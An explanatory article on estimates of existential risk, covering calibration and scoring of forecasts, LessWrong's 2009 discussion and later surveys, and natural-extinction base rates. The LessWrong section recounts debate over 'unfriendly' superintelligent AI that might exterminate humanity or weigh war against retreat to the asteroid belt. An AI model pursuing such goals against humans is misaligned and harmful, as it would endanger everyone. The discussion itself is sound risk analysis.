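# Estimates of existential risk in the coming century and why many commenters rate the chance of survival so low

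## What is being estimated and what makes a probability well calibrated

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could hold. Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists, forecasters and AI researchers have estimated its probability, usually for the present century. Their figures range from less than one in a million to more than nine in ten. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent total risk for the century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

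The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what will happen, and partly because they were estimating different events or time periods.

### The outcomes

Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count a fall below a few thousand survivors. Existential catastrophe is a wider category, which the philosopher Bostrom, whose definition most later writers use, divides into four classes. They are based on "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that any civilisation could reach. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity. It may survive but never reach maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it. It may reach maturity in an irreparably bad form, or in a good form and then ruin its prospects. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that began on Earth, so our descendants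 changing themselves into another species would not by itself count as a catastrophe.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. There is no agreed figure for that share. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another of 10 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent, which is above the first threshold but well below the second. Forecasting studies often use the death of 10 per cent of the population within five years.

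Some estimates concern the end of civilisation. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave "our present civilisation on Earth" no better than even odds of surviving the century, a phrase quoted by Aird (2020) in a public database of existential-risk estimates. Some or all of a civilisation's people could survive its end and build another.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows how these outcomes differ. In it, a nuclear war kills 99 per cent of the world's population, which today would leave some 80 million people alive. The war is a global catastrophe by any threshold and almost certainly ends present civilisation, but it does not cause human extinction. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors' descendants ever recover. Parfit thought the difference between this war and one that killed everyone was far greater than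 the difference between this war and peace, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and only extinction would rule out a human future in that time. An existential catastrophe could also involve no deaths, for example if an AI system or a world government took permanent control without killing anyone.

Scholars have confused these outcomes. Simpson, in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), reports Rees's odds as a 50 per cent probability of human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise reports the philosopher Toby Ord's "one in six" as a probability of extinction, though Ord gave it for existential catastrophe. Both errors make Rees and Ord look more pessimistic about extinction than their words support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a single extinction probability as informative only if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint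 are clear, and few of the famous estimates meet all four conditions.

### Probability, odds and time

Because the twenty-first century happens only once, a probability of extinction cannot be checked by repeated trials, as the odds of a die roll can. It is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects the event, given what that person knows. Bostrom sets a stricter standard: the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the present evidence. His example is a cave that may hold a hungry lion. Even if the cave is in fact empty, entering it is risky for someone who cannot tell.

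Many people state such judgements as odds. A probability p means odds of p to (1 − p), so a probability of one in six is odds of five to one against, and "even odds" means 50 per cent. Someone who gives humanity less than even odds of surviving puts the chance of catastrophe above one half.

A probability also needs a period. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is h in every year. Humanity's chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and its chance of getting through a hundred is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times, so the risk for the century is

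P = 1 − (1 − h)^100

A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent comes to about 9.5 per cent a century, and a risk of one in six per century is about 0.18 per cent a year. (Aird's database has 0.19 because it starts from a rounded 17 per cent.) Converting estimates to the same period can change which one seems more pessimistic. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was perhaps as high as 70 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent is higher than one in six, but Aird converts it to just under 7 per cent a century.

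The formula holds only if the yearly risk stays constant, and hardly anyone who gives a high number believes that. A risk of 1 per cent a year for eighteen years, and none afterwards, also adds up to about one in six. Whether the risk stays constant matters much more over longer periods. AGB, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation), points out that a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000 years implies a risk of only 0.007 per cent a year. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in 80 million. A participant in the same discussion objected that multiplying the chances of surviving each period proves little without an argument that the periods are independent. AGB partly agrees, saying that a humanity that had already survived 500,000 millennia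 would have excellent odds of surviving the next one.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Subjective probabilities are simple to test when a forecaster has given many of them. The forecaster is well calibrated if events they gave a 10 per cent chance happened about one time in ten, and the same match holds at 30 per cent, 70 per cent and so on.

Weather forecasters had records of this kind long before anyone kept them for world politics. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out 85 forecasts of rain made at the United States Weather Bureau:

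| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the forecaster thought rain was more likely, which statisticians call discrimination. But the probabilities were mostly too high. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at "80 per cent or more", it rained only half the time. Brier's remedy was for the forecaster to adjust the scale, which is easy for someone who has the table.

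Brier also proposed a single score for a whole set of forecasts. In the form now usual, f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = the mean of (f − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 90 per cent earns 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

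Calibration alone is not enough for a good score. In an example of Brier's, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, but those forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The real forecaster, who varied the probabilities, got a better score of about 0.10.

The score also gives forecasters no reason to announce a probability they don't believe. Someone who believes the probability is p but announces f should expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest, and therefore best, when f equals p. Brier wanted this property because forecasters had learned to game earlier scoring systems.

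Scoring forecasts by their squared error has a weakness for very rare events. If nothing happens, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. The difference is too small to show up in an average, even though one forecaster thinks the danger is ten times as great as the other does. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore recommends a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives a score of minus infinity if it happens, which no later forecast can offset. Absolute certainty deserves that penalty, but the logarithmic score still requires events against which to test the forecasts.

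### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Suppose three people put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1, 17 and 50 per cent. If people are alive in 2101, they can calculate the forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better, as 0.0001, 0.029 and 0.25. The 1 per cent forecast would score best whether the true risk had been one in a million or nine in ten, because survivors can only observe that extinction did not happen. If it had happened, the 50 per cent forecast would have scored best, but nobody would have been alive to calculate the scores.

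Even without that difficulty, one event is too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, just as a single dry day does not refute a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain. Forecasts of existential catastrophes that leave survivors are hardly easier to check, because a collapse counts as existential only if it is permanent, and the survivors could not tell for centuries whether it was.

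The data scientist Steven Stern, in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), concludes that there is no basis for thinking Ord's numbers are calibrated, and that they are more useful as a ranking of dangers. He is right about calibration, but a ranking leaves out information that governments need. To decide how much to spend on a danger, a government needs to know whether its probability is nearer one in ten or one in ten thousand. The remaining way to judge a number is by indirect evidence about the people and the reasoning behind it.

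One source of such evidence is how well the same people forecast events that do resolve. A tournament in 2022 put 172 questions to 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record on questions that resolve within a few years. By September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the questions had answers. Accuracy on them had almost no correlation with the forecasters' views on existential risk. So neither the pessimists nor the optimists can yet point to a better record. Thirty-eight questions are few, and skill at guessing the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at judging whether civilisation will fall. Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off: the questions that resolve quickly are of doubtful relevance, and the relevant ones take decades. (They also propose scoring forecasters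 on how well they predict one another's answers.)

Estimates can be checked for internal consistency without waiting to see what happens. Karger and colleagues give the example of people who rate a war within the next three years as less likely than a war in each individual year, which is impossible. Someone who gives each year an independent 5 per cent chance of war should give the three years together about 14 per cent. Similarly, a person's estimate of extinction from all causes can't coherently be lower than their estimate of extinction from AI. Such checks help identify careless answers, but they can't show which careful answer is right, since a person who says 0.1 per cent and a person who says 90 per cent may both be consistent.

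When an estimate comes from a model, critics can examine its inputs and logic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) adds that a calculated probability is the probability of disaster given that the argument is sound, and the argument may contain a bad theory, a bad model or an arithmetic error. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed. If the probability of disaster is one in a thousand when the calculation is flawed, the total is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The paper applies this reasoning to safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The possibility of error matters most for very small probabilities, and much less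 for an estimate of 10 or 20 per cent.

### Outside view, inside view and group averages

Much of the disagreement over the inputs is about whether to start from the outside view or the inside view. An estimator taking the outside view finds a class of similar cases and works out how often the event happened in it, which gives a base rate. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because the Moon's craters record past impacts. Stern cites their calculation that the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century is about one in 300 million. An estimator taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as what a technology could do, who might misuse it, and which safeguards might fail.

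The outside view has a good record on ordinary questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that predicts no change will do well on such questions until one of the events occurs.

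For humanity as a whole, it is hard to choose the reference class. One rule of thumb gives anything that has lasted a certain time an even chance of lasting as long again. AGB applied it to civilisation, which is about 10,000 years old, and got a risk of roughly 0.7 per cent a century. Our species is some twenty times older, so using its age instead makes the risk twenty times smaller. Another participant preferred to start from life on Earth, which has lasted billions of years. Bostrom objects that a long history of surviving volcanoes and asteroids provides good evidence about those hazards but very little about engineered viruses or machine intelligence, which no earlier generation had to survive. Anyone who accepts this must rely on the inside view for the hazards that matter most, which are also the ones with the least evidence.

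Summarizing a group's estimates in one figure requires choosing an average, and that choice can matter as much as the group's beliefs. The median is the middle answer. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and a few very high answers pull it up because nobody can offset them by answering below zero. If nine people say 1 per cent and one says 71 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 8 per cent.

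Those are the real figures, as Aird recorded them, for the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019, when its users were estimating the chance that no humans would be alive in 2100. Both averages are defensible. The median describes the typical member and, in the 2022 tournament, was clearly more accurate than individual forecasters on short-run questions. The mean also reflects the minority's alarm, which is reasonable if the minority may know something. By March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the Metaculus mean was 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction. That is five times the 2019 median but below the 2019 mean, so alarm can appear to have risen or fallen depending on which 2019 average is used.

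## The 2009 LessWrong discussion of surviving the next hundred years

LessWrong is a website whose members discuss how to reason well and have worried from the start about how humanity might end. It opened in 2009 (Gwern, 2025, *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*), and many of its first members came from Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. That spring, a member called ciphergoth started a discussion titled *The mind-killer* (2009), after the site's nickname for politics, a subject most members avoided. Ciphergoth argued that they should take it up because nobody can do much about existential risk without changing what governments, businesses or large numbers of people decide. Ciphergoth also supposed that few readers would put humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years above 95 per cent, and that plenty might put it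 below 50.

Ciphergoth had not polled anyone, and the replies don't show a crowd of pessimists. Only five commenters gave a figure of their own for the coming century:

| Chance of survival | What had to survive |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Humanity, in a form that still deserves the name |
| 30%, then revised to 50% | More than a tenth of the population, to 2100 |
| Above 95% | Humanity "or its uploads" (minds copied into computers) |
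| 99.999% | Humanity |
| About 99.9999%, with a very wide margin | At least one biological human |

Three of the five are above 95 per cent, though it was mostly the optimists whom other members asked to explain themselves.

The five also had different events in mind. The commenter who gave less than 50 per cent had no wish to prevent the outcome, hoped that humanity would evolve into something more rational, and did not see how anyone could still call the result "humanity". Under Bostrom's definition that would be no catastrophe at all. Another member went the other way and counted a return to the Stone Age as practically the same as extinction, since the survivors would have lost everything that people had learned. (A third objected that Stone Age humans had already shown that they could build an advanced society in some tens of thousands of years.)

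### Which hazards the commenters feared

Commenters who raised global warming and nuclear war mostly did so to dismiss them as existential risks. A commenter named Alan argued that warming limits itself, because only continued growth in wealth and population would produce the emissions, and that even if it killed billions, billions more would survive at higher latitudes. He expected nuclear wars to be fought by second-rank powers with 20-kiloton bombs, which he thought might change building codes but would not end the species. Others thought a full-scale nuclear war was more likely than he did, especially by accident, and feared that warming could destabilise politics, but they agreed that neither was likely to cause human extinction. Alan thought any existential risk would come from dangers nobody had thought of yet.

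The remaining risks came from new technology, including engineered disease, self-replicating molecular machines, and above all AI. One commenter quoted Yudkowsky's quip that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, which another commenter doubted.

The members who feared AI most meant "unfriendly" AI, the site's term for a machine far more intelligent than people whose goals are incompatible with human survival. Their usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into more of them. They argued that such an AI, unlike other hazards, would leave no survivors. A plague would miss people on remote islands or with genetic resistance, and they could rebuild, but nobody, they said, could hide from a superior intelligence, even one merely indifferent to humans. A sceptic replied that humans are an unfriendly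 superior intelligence to fieldmice, yet fieldmice are still here. Others answered that many other species have not survived, that people pursue their goals half-heartedly compared with what a machine could do, and that fieldmice, unlike humans, can't build a rival to the intelligence that threatens them.

A harder objection for the pessimists came from a commenter who thought unfriendly AI somewhat likely but extermination by it very unlikely. The commenter argued that intelligence alone might not win a war, and that an AI with a reasonable chance of losing or being badly damaged would do better to avoid one. A paperclip-making AI, for example, could leave for the asteroid belt. The commenter asked those who had voted the comment down how probable they thought extermination was, but nobody gave a number, and the conversation moved on to whether squirrels could inherit civilisation. The argument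 works only for an AI of limited strength, since one that could win easily would have no reason to leave the Earth's materials alone. But the pessimists still needed to estimate how likely an unfriendly AI was to exterminate humanity.

### Rebuilding the pessimistic estimate

The only commenter in *The mind-killer* who showed how a low number came about had in mind a catastrophe that kills 90 per cent of the population by 2100. The estimate begins with a 70 per cent chance that by then an AI rapidly improves itself to far beyond human level ("foom", in the site's slang), provided that nothing else goes wrong first. The chance that such an AI would be unfriendly was three quarters. Few of the goals an AI could have would be good for people, the commenter reasoned, and whoever built the first one probably wouldn't think about the consequences. Together:

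0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525

The commenter wrote 55 per cent, then added "some more" for engineered pandemics and future inventions, which brought the chance of avoiding the catastrophe down to 30 per cent.

That "some more" is a large amount. If the chance of surviving AI is 47.5 per cent and the chance of surviving everything is 30 per cent, the other hazards must have a combined probability of about 37 per cent in the worlds where AI does not strike. Most people who study pandemics would give a risk that large more than half a sentence.

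The commenter then decided that such an explicit model was too much like planning (people tend to trust their detailed plans too much) and changed the answer to 50 per cent. AI alone had accounted for 52.5 per cent, so at least one of the inputs had to fall. If the other hazards stay at 37 per cent, AI's share must drop to about 21 per cent. The final number no longer follows from the calculation, and the commenter did not say which input had changed.

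The calculation also assumes that any unfriendly AI would kill at least nine people in ten. The asteroid-belt argument is an objection to this assumption. If an unfriendly AI had only a 50 per cent chance of killing that many, AI's contribution would halve to about 26 per cent. Later writers split the path to an AI catastrophe into more stages, each with its own probability.

### The case for 99.999 per cent

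The commenter who put survival at 99.999 per cent, a risk of one in 100,000, took the outside view. They grouped AI research with other well-funded fields that had made extraordinary claims for decades without fulfilling them. They argued that hardly any such field had delivered what it promised, and that hardly any disruptive technology had taken off overnight. Even if AI delivered and took off overnight, they argued, the destruction of humanity would be far from certain.

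Another member accepted this method and showed that it could not produce so small a number. Suppose that every decade has the same unknown chance p of producing human-level AI, and that before any evidence all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After n decades of failure, the chance of success in the next one is

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession. Researchers had been promising AI since about 1950, which made six failed decades by 2009 and gave a chance of 1 in 8 for the next. In the same way, someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias 20 times and sees no heads should conclude that heads are rare, at something like 1 in 20, but has no grounds for 1 in 100,000. To get down to that figure from failures alone would take nearly a million years of unsuccessful AI research.

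If the rule is extended to the nine decades before 2100, the chance of at least one success is 9/16, or 56 per cent, which is fairly close to the pessimist's 70. But this doesn't support the pessimist, because the rule starts from a poor assumption. With no failures it gives 1 in 2, which means the 1950s had an even chance of producing human-level AI, and that is far too generous. The rule also doesn't measure whether the AI would be dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that slow progress is evidence about when a runaway AI might arrive, but hardly about whether one is possible. The calculation does refute the claim that a record of broken promises justifies near-certainty.

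Another reply was about hazards nobody had listed. Extinction could happen in many ways, and people underestimate the chance of an event with many possible causes when they aren't picturing a particular one. To be 99.999 per cent sure of survival, a person must be confident that the combined risk from all known dangers is tiny and that nobody will discover or invent a new danger in the next hundred years.

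People do badly at this level of confidence even on questions with known answers. In the survey reported in *2011 Survey Results* (2011), LessWrong readers guessed the year Newton published his *Principia* and stated how sure they were of being close enough. Of those who said they were 100 per cent sure, 28.6 per cent were wrong. That is a single question, and a historical date is not much like the end of the world, but the result gives some reason to distrust certainty. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments also applies here. Schneier (2009) had passed it on to readers of his security blog that February in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*. If the argument from AI's record had one chance in a hundred of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the total risk would be eleven times the commenter's figure.

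### How far to defer to people who disagree

The quickest reply to the 99.999 per cent estimate ignored the hazards altogether. Its author appealed to a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, under which two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and know each other's probabilities, cannot go on disagreeing. Real people fall short of that, as the author admitted, but they should still give some weight to one another's views. Suppose the optimist allows only a 0.1 per cent chance that the members who say 50 per cent have it right. The risk becomes

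0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

or about fifty times the original figure. Survival drops from 99.999 to 99.95 per cent.

Deference of this kind changes an optimist's estimate by a larger factor than a pessimist's. A little trust in the pessimists multiplies an optimist's tiny risk estimate by fifty, while a pessimist who started at 50 per cent and gave nine tenths of the weight to the optimist would still estimate the risk at 5 per cent.

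The optimist rejected the calculation, replying that anyone who counts a small group of believers in runaway AI must also count the seven billion people who don't believe in it, many of them very clever. This fails as a head count, because most of those people had never considered the question and so had no estimate to average in. But the objection does find a weakness. Any group can announce a 50 per cent chance of doom, and anyone who grants it 0.1 per cent trust will end up with a risk of at least one in 2,000. The argument therefore depends on the justification for the 0.1 per cent. The commenter who made the calculation called that figure "ridiculously low" without giving a reason, while another thought it defensible, since large groups of smart people are often wrong about the distant future.

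### Averaging over an uncertain exponent

The fifth estimate was a probability of extinction of "10^(-6 +/- 4)". The best guess is one in a million, and the margin is four powers of ten either way, from one in ten billion to one in a hundred. Its author doubted that anyone could predict unprecedented events to within a factor of ten in the odds. (If so, "even odds" tells us very little, since a factor of ten either way runs from 9 to 91 per cent.)

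A critic saw a contradiction here, arguing that someone who does not understand a danger cannot know that its probability is below some limit. The commenter answered that the margin was already a huge admission of ignorance, and that it still left over 80 per cent confidence that the risk was under 1 per cent.

Anyone who has to act on such a range needs a single number. *Metauncertainty* (2009), a LessWrong post to which a participant in the discussion linked, shows that the right one is the mean. Let f(p) be how plausible each probability p seems, and let q be the probability that the forecaster announces. Under the logarithmic score the forecaster should expect

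∫ f(p) [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] dp = m log q + (1 − m) log(1 − q)

where m is the mean of p. This is greatest when q equals m. So people who cannot tell whether they are 99 or 99.999 per cent sure should bet as if they were about 99.5 per cent sure.

The commenter put the mean of the extinction estimate at roughly 0.001, a thousand times the best guess. Whether that is right depends on what "+/- 4" means. If every exponent from −10 to −2 is equally likely, then

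mean = (10^−2 − 10^−10) ÷ (8 × ln 10) ≈ 0.0005

which is half the commenter's figure. More often, though, a margin of this kind stands for a standard deviation, and values outside it are possible. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the odds follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 4. The mean probability of extinction is then about 7 per cent.

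Both calculations start from one in a million and four powers of ten, but their different upper tails make one result more than a hundred times the other. The even spread rules out any probability above 1 per cent, while the bell curve gives a weight of nearly 7 per cent to the possibility that extinction is more likely than not. That possibility alone accounts for over four fifths of the bell curve's mean.

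The commenter's words fit the bell curve better. It gives 84 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent, which agrees with "over 80", whereas the even spread would make this certain. Taken literally, an estimate meant to rebut the pessimists implies about a 93 per cent chance of survival, below the 95 per cent that the commenter thought most rational people should exceed. The implied 7 per cent risk is not a reliable finding, because nobody has evidence about the shape of the curve's tail. But someone that unsure of the exponent can't treat the risk as negligible, and the commenter did say that even one in a million was worth worrying about, given the stakes. For a wider class of disasters (billions of deaths or total enslavement within a century, or extinction within a thousand years), the commenter's average was about 15 per cent.

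Averages like these are easy to misunderstand in conversation. A person who says "we should treat it as a 0.1 per cent risk" may think that every credible model gives a lower figure. A listener whose own model gives 0.01 per cent might then raise their estimate, even though the speaker thinks that model is too pessimistic.

### Whether the community was biased

The commenter who proposed the uncertain exponent also argued that LessWrong as a community was probably biased towards pessimism. Nobody there had secret information, so their low estimates had to come from their models. Simple inductive models, such as one based on how often a species of a given size survives any particular hundred years, put the chance of survival above 95 per cent, and humanity's long survival so far seems to support a high estimate too. The community's estimates were generally lower than this, and lower than those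 of most people, including most rational atheists. The commenter suggested that the bias perhaps came from a fondness for vivid stories or from the kind of people the site attracted, but did not use this argument against any individual's estimate.

Another member agreed that an unusual belief is suspect when one knows nothing else about it, but replied that one then has to look at the reasons for it. Bostrom's objection to relying on humanity's past survival also applies to the species record.

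*The mind-killer* does, however, contain some evidence of pressure to agree. A newcomer, Byrnema, suggested that a much more intelligent AI would love humanity. Others answered that Yudkowsky had dealt with this at great length, and one said that most of them were there because they respected him. Byrnema replied, with a written sigh, that she had no beliefs prior to what she might learn from him, and later complained that the others had used authority and shaming instead of the truth. Her suggestion was weak, and several of the replies gave reasons for rejecting it. But people who have learned about a subject from the same essays tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them giving an estimate of 50 per cent is much weaker evidence than the same estimate from ten people who had formed their views independently.

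The critic of the community also attributed its numbers to the way people argue about risk. People argue passionately over whether a risk is closer to 10 or 90 per cent but hardly care whether it is one in ten million or one in a billion, although the two gaps are about equally large in terms of odds. Most objections therefore come from people on the other side of 50 per cent, which biases stated numbers towards the middle.

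There is little evidence that debate moves estimates towards 50 per cent. One commenter in the discussion did move to 50 per cent, but unprompted and within a single comment, and neither of the most optimistic members changed their estimates. The forecasting tournament of 2022 is a better test, because it was set up to see whether experts and superforecasters could persuade one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median probabilities of human extinction by 2100 of 6 per cent for the experts and 1 per cent for the superforecasters, both far from 50. A reply in the 2009 discussion offered a simpler explanation, that people have no intuitive grasp of probabilities far from even odds. That would produce estimates in the tens of per cent without any debate.

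### The LessWrong surveys

LessWrong's first survey, run that same spring, gave better figures for what its readers believed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who began the site's surveys according to *The LessWrong Community Census*, published the results as *Survey Results* (2009). He asked for the probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90 per cent of humanity, and later surveys kept the question. In the table, the "middle half" excludes the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

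| Survey | People surveyed | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 73.1% | 80% | not given |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 67.6% | 80% | 50–90% |
| 2023 | 558 | 57.6% | 65% | 30–80% |
| 2024 | 279 | 61.3% | 70% | 35–90% |

Ciphergoth's guess described the extremes fairly well. In 2011 no more than a quarter of the answers can have been above 90 per cent, and about a quarter were at 50 or below. But the typical reader put the odds of avoiding the catastrophe at four to one. The first survey's mean was also not far below the 79 per cent chance of survival that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave humanity, a result LessWrong commenters often cited. The question also counts disasters that leave up to a tenth of humanity alive, so the same readers would presumably have given extinction a lower probability.

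The surveys offer mixed support for the charge of bias. Answers ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, which is hardly a consensus. In odds, though, that range spans only a factor of nine, which is narrow for a question the critic thought nobody could answer to within a factor of ten. One member analysed the answers of 822 people from *2011 Survey Results* and found that those with the closest ties to the site, measured by time spent there, reading of its core essays and votes received, gave humanity lower odds of survival. They were also more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. Among all respondents, engineered pandemics got the most votes (194), ahead of AI (180) and nuclear war (151). The essays may have persuaded their readers, with good arguments or bad, or the site may have kept people who were already worried, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

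The respondents were also not a representative sample. In 2009, 96 per cent were male and their average age was 27. One reader of the results noted how many worked with computers or in engineering, and worried that the site could become an echo chamber.

Turnout has varied widely since. *2022 Survey Results* (2022) lists 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. The 2023 results, which LessWrong's *Surveys* page credits to the member Screwtape, are also less reliable because the question's title mentioned "global catastrophic risk" while its text asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Some people may have answered the wrong way round. Screwtape noticed the conflict and in 2024 asked for the probability of a catastrophe. The 236 people who answered gave a mean of 38.7 per cent and a median of 30, which the table shows subtracted from 100. The converted figures are close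 enough to those of 2023 to suggest that most people had read the earlier question correctly.

Between 2009 and 2024, the median chance of avoiding the catastrophe fell from 80 to 70 per cent. At a constant yearly risk, it would have risen to 83 per cent, because fifteen of the dangerous years had passed safely. The medians imply that the yearly risk nearly doubled, from about 0.25 to 0.47 per cent. Some of the rise may reflect who answered. Only about half of the 2024 respondents said that they had taken an earlier survey, and the call for the next round, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), also invites people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent".

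## Estimates from humanity's age and place in history

One commenter in the 2009 discussion defended a high chance of survival by asking how often a species survives any given century. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how high the risk of human extinction from natural causes could be, without listing any hazards. Humans have lasted at least 200,000 years, so they have survived every natural danger of that period, including dangers that nobody has identified.

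### How low the natural risk must be

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same h in every year. The chance of surviving 200,000 years is then

(1 − h)^200,000 ≈ e^(−200,000h)

If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving until now. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. Over a century, these two risks come to about 0.7 and 0.11 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the first as an almost certain upper limit on the natural risk and the second as a likely one.

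Earlier starting points give lower limits:

| Starting point | Years survived | Risk per century that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Risk per century that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (fossils from Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 0.11% | 0.7% |
| Modern humans (fossils from Morocco) | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
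| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The last row limits estimates of the risk to the whole lineage, but it is weaker evidence about the risk to any one species. The genus survived for two million years while *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and other species within it died out.

A 10 per cent chance of having survived also does not imply a 10 per cent chance that the risk is higher. The two are equal only for someone who initially thought every value of h equally plausible, and that person would estimate the risk for the next century at about 0.05 per cent. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still arrive at an estimate above the limit.

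Other species provide a check, because their extinctions had little effect on whether anyone would be around to study them. The highest estimate for mammals that the paper cites is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 0.018 per cent a century. Another estimate, for mammals since the dinosaurs died out, is 0.4, or 0.004 per cent a century. Among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Either figure implies a risk of roughly 0.01 per cent a century. All of these rates are well below 0.11 per cent. Humans probably face less risk than a typical mammal because they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, though their large bodies and slow reproduction increase the risk.

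The frequency of natural disasters is a second check. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years, and mass extinctions of any size have occurred about once in thirty million. Only very large volcanic eruptions may be more frequent than the 1 in 87,000 limit, with one estimate putting them at once every 17,000 years. (The paper mistakenly says that this rate also exceeds the 1 in 14,000 limit.) But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which took place 74,000 years ago, so most eruptions of this class evidently do not threaten the species.

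The limits hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and putting 81 in place of 200,000 in the formula gives a 10 per cent limit of 2.8 per cent a year, or 94 per cent a century, which rules out almost nothing. The record helps a little with dangers that are partly natural, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural hazards together could have been before. Anyone who estimates a total risk of several per cent for this century must attribute nearly all of it to human activity.

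### Whether survivors can trust the record

People can look back only over histories in which their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose that an enormous volcanic eruption has a chance P of happening in each million years, and that humans have a chance Q of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, the proportion with an eruption is

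PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 per cent and the chance of surviving one is 10 per cent, survivors would find eruptions in only about 9 per cent of past periods. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, and this factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. If so, humanity's 200,000-year record of survival is worthless as evidence about the risk of extinction, since extinction is such an event.

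As a possible illustration, they plotted the Earth's impact craters by age and size and found no recent giant craters. This gap would be unsurprising even without an anthropic shadow, because giant impacts are rare and the recent past is short. A commenter who replotted the data in the online discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* found even less sign of a shadow.

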